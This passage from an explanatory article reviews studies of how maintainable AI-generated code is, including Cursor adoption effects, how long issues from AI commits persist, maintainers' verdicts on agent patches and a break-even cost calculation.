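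The pass rate after the change is a better measure, but it also depends on whether the original program worked. On the original xCodeEval problems, MaintainCoder raised GPT-4o-mini's pass rate from 46% to 57%. This gain is proportionally larger than the one after the change, so having more working programs to start from could explain the whole improvement. That explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek-V3, where MaintainCoder barely changed the original pass rate (75% to 77%) but raised the rate after the change from 21.9% to 36.7%. So the way a program is written can affect whether a model can change it. It is unclear which feature helped, because MaintainCoder's programs differ in length, comments and structure.

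### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that had added a configuration file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It used the date of that file as the date of adoption and compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file, using monthly data from January 2024 to August 2025.

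The study uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the projects that adopted Cursor. If warnings rise by 50 in the adopting projects and by 20 in similar projects over the same months, the estimated effect is 30. This removes both fixed differences between projects and trends that affect all of them. The method assumes that without Cursor, both groups would have changed in the same way.

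| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | no |
| Lines added | +28.6% | yes |
| Static analyser warnings | +30.3% | yes |
| Total Cognitive Complexity | +41.6% | yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | no |

Adopters added roughly three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain in speed disappeared after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed higher throughout the six months after adoption.

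Warnings and complexity are totals for a whole project, so they rise as the project grows. A second model by He and colleagues tracks how size, speed and quality affect one another over time. Code growth explained most of the increase in both totals. After accounting for that growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. The study is therefore good evidence that adopters had more code to maintain, but weaker evidence that each line was worse.

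Complexity also appears to slow later work, according to the same model. He et al. report that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the next month by 64.5%. But the published coefficient is −0.718, which implies a reduction of about 39% if both quantities are logarithms, as they seem to be. Either way, complexity explains only part of the lost speed. He et al. estimate that it would take a roughly threefold increase in complexity to cancel the gain from Cursor, and they measured an increase of only 41.6%. They think many developers tried the tool, became frustrated and used it less.

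The number of lines added is a poor measure of productivity, since a team can do useful work by removing duplication while adding few lines. A configuration file shows that someone tried Cursor, but not that the whole team kept using it. Warnings and complexity increased more in projects where the people who edited that file also wrote most of the code, which makes it more likely that Cursor contributed to the increases. Many projects in both groups may have used other AI tools, so the estimates describe the effect of adding Cursor to existing habits. Half of the projects that adopted Cursor had three or fewer contributors, and a company with mandatory review might see a different pattern.

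### How long issues stay in the code

A flaw does little harm if someone fixes it quickly, so Liu and colleagues checked whether the issues that AI-authored commits had introduced were still in each project's latest version. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) remained.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
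| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The oldest group has about the same share of issues left as the newest, whereas it should have far fewer if developers removed issues at a steady rate. This is consistent with developers removing most issues within weeks and rarely returning to the rest, although the groups also come from different commits and tool versions.

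How long a problem stays in the code varies widely. In one project, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude introduced it. In another, the agent Devin used a variable that didn't exist, which would crash the program whenever that line ran, and the error remained for 42 days. In a third, Devin added a network request without a time limit in December 2024, and it was still there when the study ended.

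The 22.7% figure doesn't measure how much harm the issues do, since an unused variable can stay for years without harming anyone, while a crash may do its damage in one afternoon. The study also counts an issue as gone if someone deletes or rewrites the whole file for another reason. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the automatic label was right in 84.8% of cases. Most importantly, the study tracked no human-written commits, so 22.7% could be higher or lower than the rate for human code. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which code smells in human code also lasted a long time.

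AI-authored commits also fix problems. In the same data, they fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a small net improvement. The balance was worse for more serious issues. The commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, and more correctness issues than they fixed.

### What maintainers reject

Maintainers have to maintain the code they accept, so their decisions reflect how much work they expect it to take. According to The Decoder, the maintainers in METR's review were four experienced developers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects. They judged 296 AI-generated patches.

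Reviewers reject some good human work too, so METR used human-written patches as a baseline. The share of patches that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. After adjusting for how reviewers judged the human patches, METR put the agents' real success rate at about half the benchmark score. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model.

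These decisions are forecasts, since nobody merged the patches and measured the work that followed. Some rejections were for functional errors, not poor quality. Because the agents couldn't revise their patches, METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do.

FrontierCode's results are more favourable, since frontier models lost few points when their scores also covered quality. But the models in Kadam's tests are newer than the ones METR studied, and an LLM judge awards the quality marks, so it is hard to tell whether agents have improved or the judge is more lenient than a maintainer.

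Data from companies that monitor code is weaker evidence still. Besides the rise in copied code, the analytics vendor GitClear reports a fall in the share of moved code, which is a sign of refactoring. Kadam classes this as grey literature, meaning it hasn't been through academic review. Even if the trends are accurate, they can't show that AI is the cause, because hiring, deadlines and the mix of projects changed over the same years. He et al., who used a comparison group, found no significant rise in duplication after projects adopted Cursor.

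### If agents do the maintenance

These concerns may all matter less if people stop maintaining code by hand. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds and go through nine copies of a discount rule without tiring. If models keep improving, next year's agent may clean up today's code for a fraction of what it costs now, so a team could be paying now for tidiness that will soon be almost free. He and colleagues note that complexity metrics were designed for human-written code and may penalise patterns that a machine can easily check.

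Several findings support this argument. AI-authored commits already remove slightly more code smells than they add. Kadam found that stronger models write more maintainable code. In Chapados and colleagues' experiment, agents given a list of overly complex functions kept structural erosion close to zero, although much of this effect came from splitting functions.

However, the argument holds completely only if agents work equally well in good and bad code, and the evidence on this is mixed. MaintainCoder's programs were easier for GPT-4o-mini to change, but that is a weak model by current standards. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, Claude Code used only modestly fewer tokens on cleaner projects. In SlopCodeBench, erosion hardly predicted whether an agent's next extension would pass.

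Some problems also don't get easier to fix as models improve. A better agent can split a long function because everything it needs is in the code, but it can't recover the reason for an odd-looking check if nobody recorded it, or undo decisions that people based on a wrong figure. These limits apply more to missing explanations and error masking than to length or complexity.

People may also need to understand code they didn't write, for example to approve a change or take over when the agent fails. Borg and colleagues warn of "cognitive debt", in which developers hand over so much thinking that they no longer understand their own system. They suggest that teams choose which components should stay under human control, much as pilots sometimes land by hand to keep their skills. Their experiment didn't measure this loss of understanding.

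### A break-even calculation

If writing code with AI saves S minutes but each later change takes E extra minutes, the time saved is gone after S/E changes.

In the first phase of Borg and colleagues' experiment, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI, but this is only a rough guide because the developers were not randomly assigned to use it. At that rate, AI would save about 184 minutes on a feature that takes ten hours by hand. The median later change to code written without AI took 173 minutes, and the table shows what happens if changes to AI-assisted code take more or less time than that.

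| Extra time per later change | Basis | Changes needed to use up the saving |
|---|---|---|
| −37 minutes | difference between the medians in the trial | never |
| 17 minutes | assumed slowdown of 10% | 11 |
| 38 minutes | upper end of the trial's 95% interval | 5 |

The trial can't rule out any of these cases. Even the last case is harmless for a script that someone runs once and deletes. But a central part of a product may change dozens of times, so a slowdown too small for the trial to detect could cancel the benefit.

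The argument about improving agents changes this sum. Wang and colleagues define the total cost of maintaining a program as the expected sum of the costs of its changes, with each later cost multiplied by a further discount factor γ. The extra time can be treated in the same way:

total extra time = E + γE + γ²E + … = E / (1 − γ), for γ below 1

If the penalty starts at E = 38 minutes and shrinks by 30% with each change (γ = 0.7), the total penalty never exceeds 127 minutes and the team keeps part of its saving. If the code decays and the penalty grows by 20% with each change, the saving is gone by the fourth change.

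Rare failures need a separate term in the calculation. If one in a hundred such features contains a hidden error that later takes 40 hours to trace and repair, this adds an average of 24 minutes per feature, a small part of the 184 minutes saved. If one in ten does, it adds 240 minutes, which is more than the time saved even before counting the time spent on later changes.
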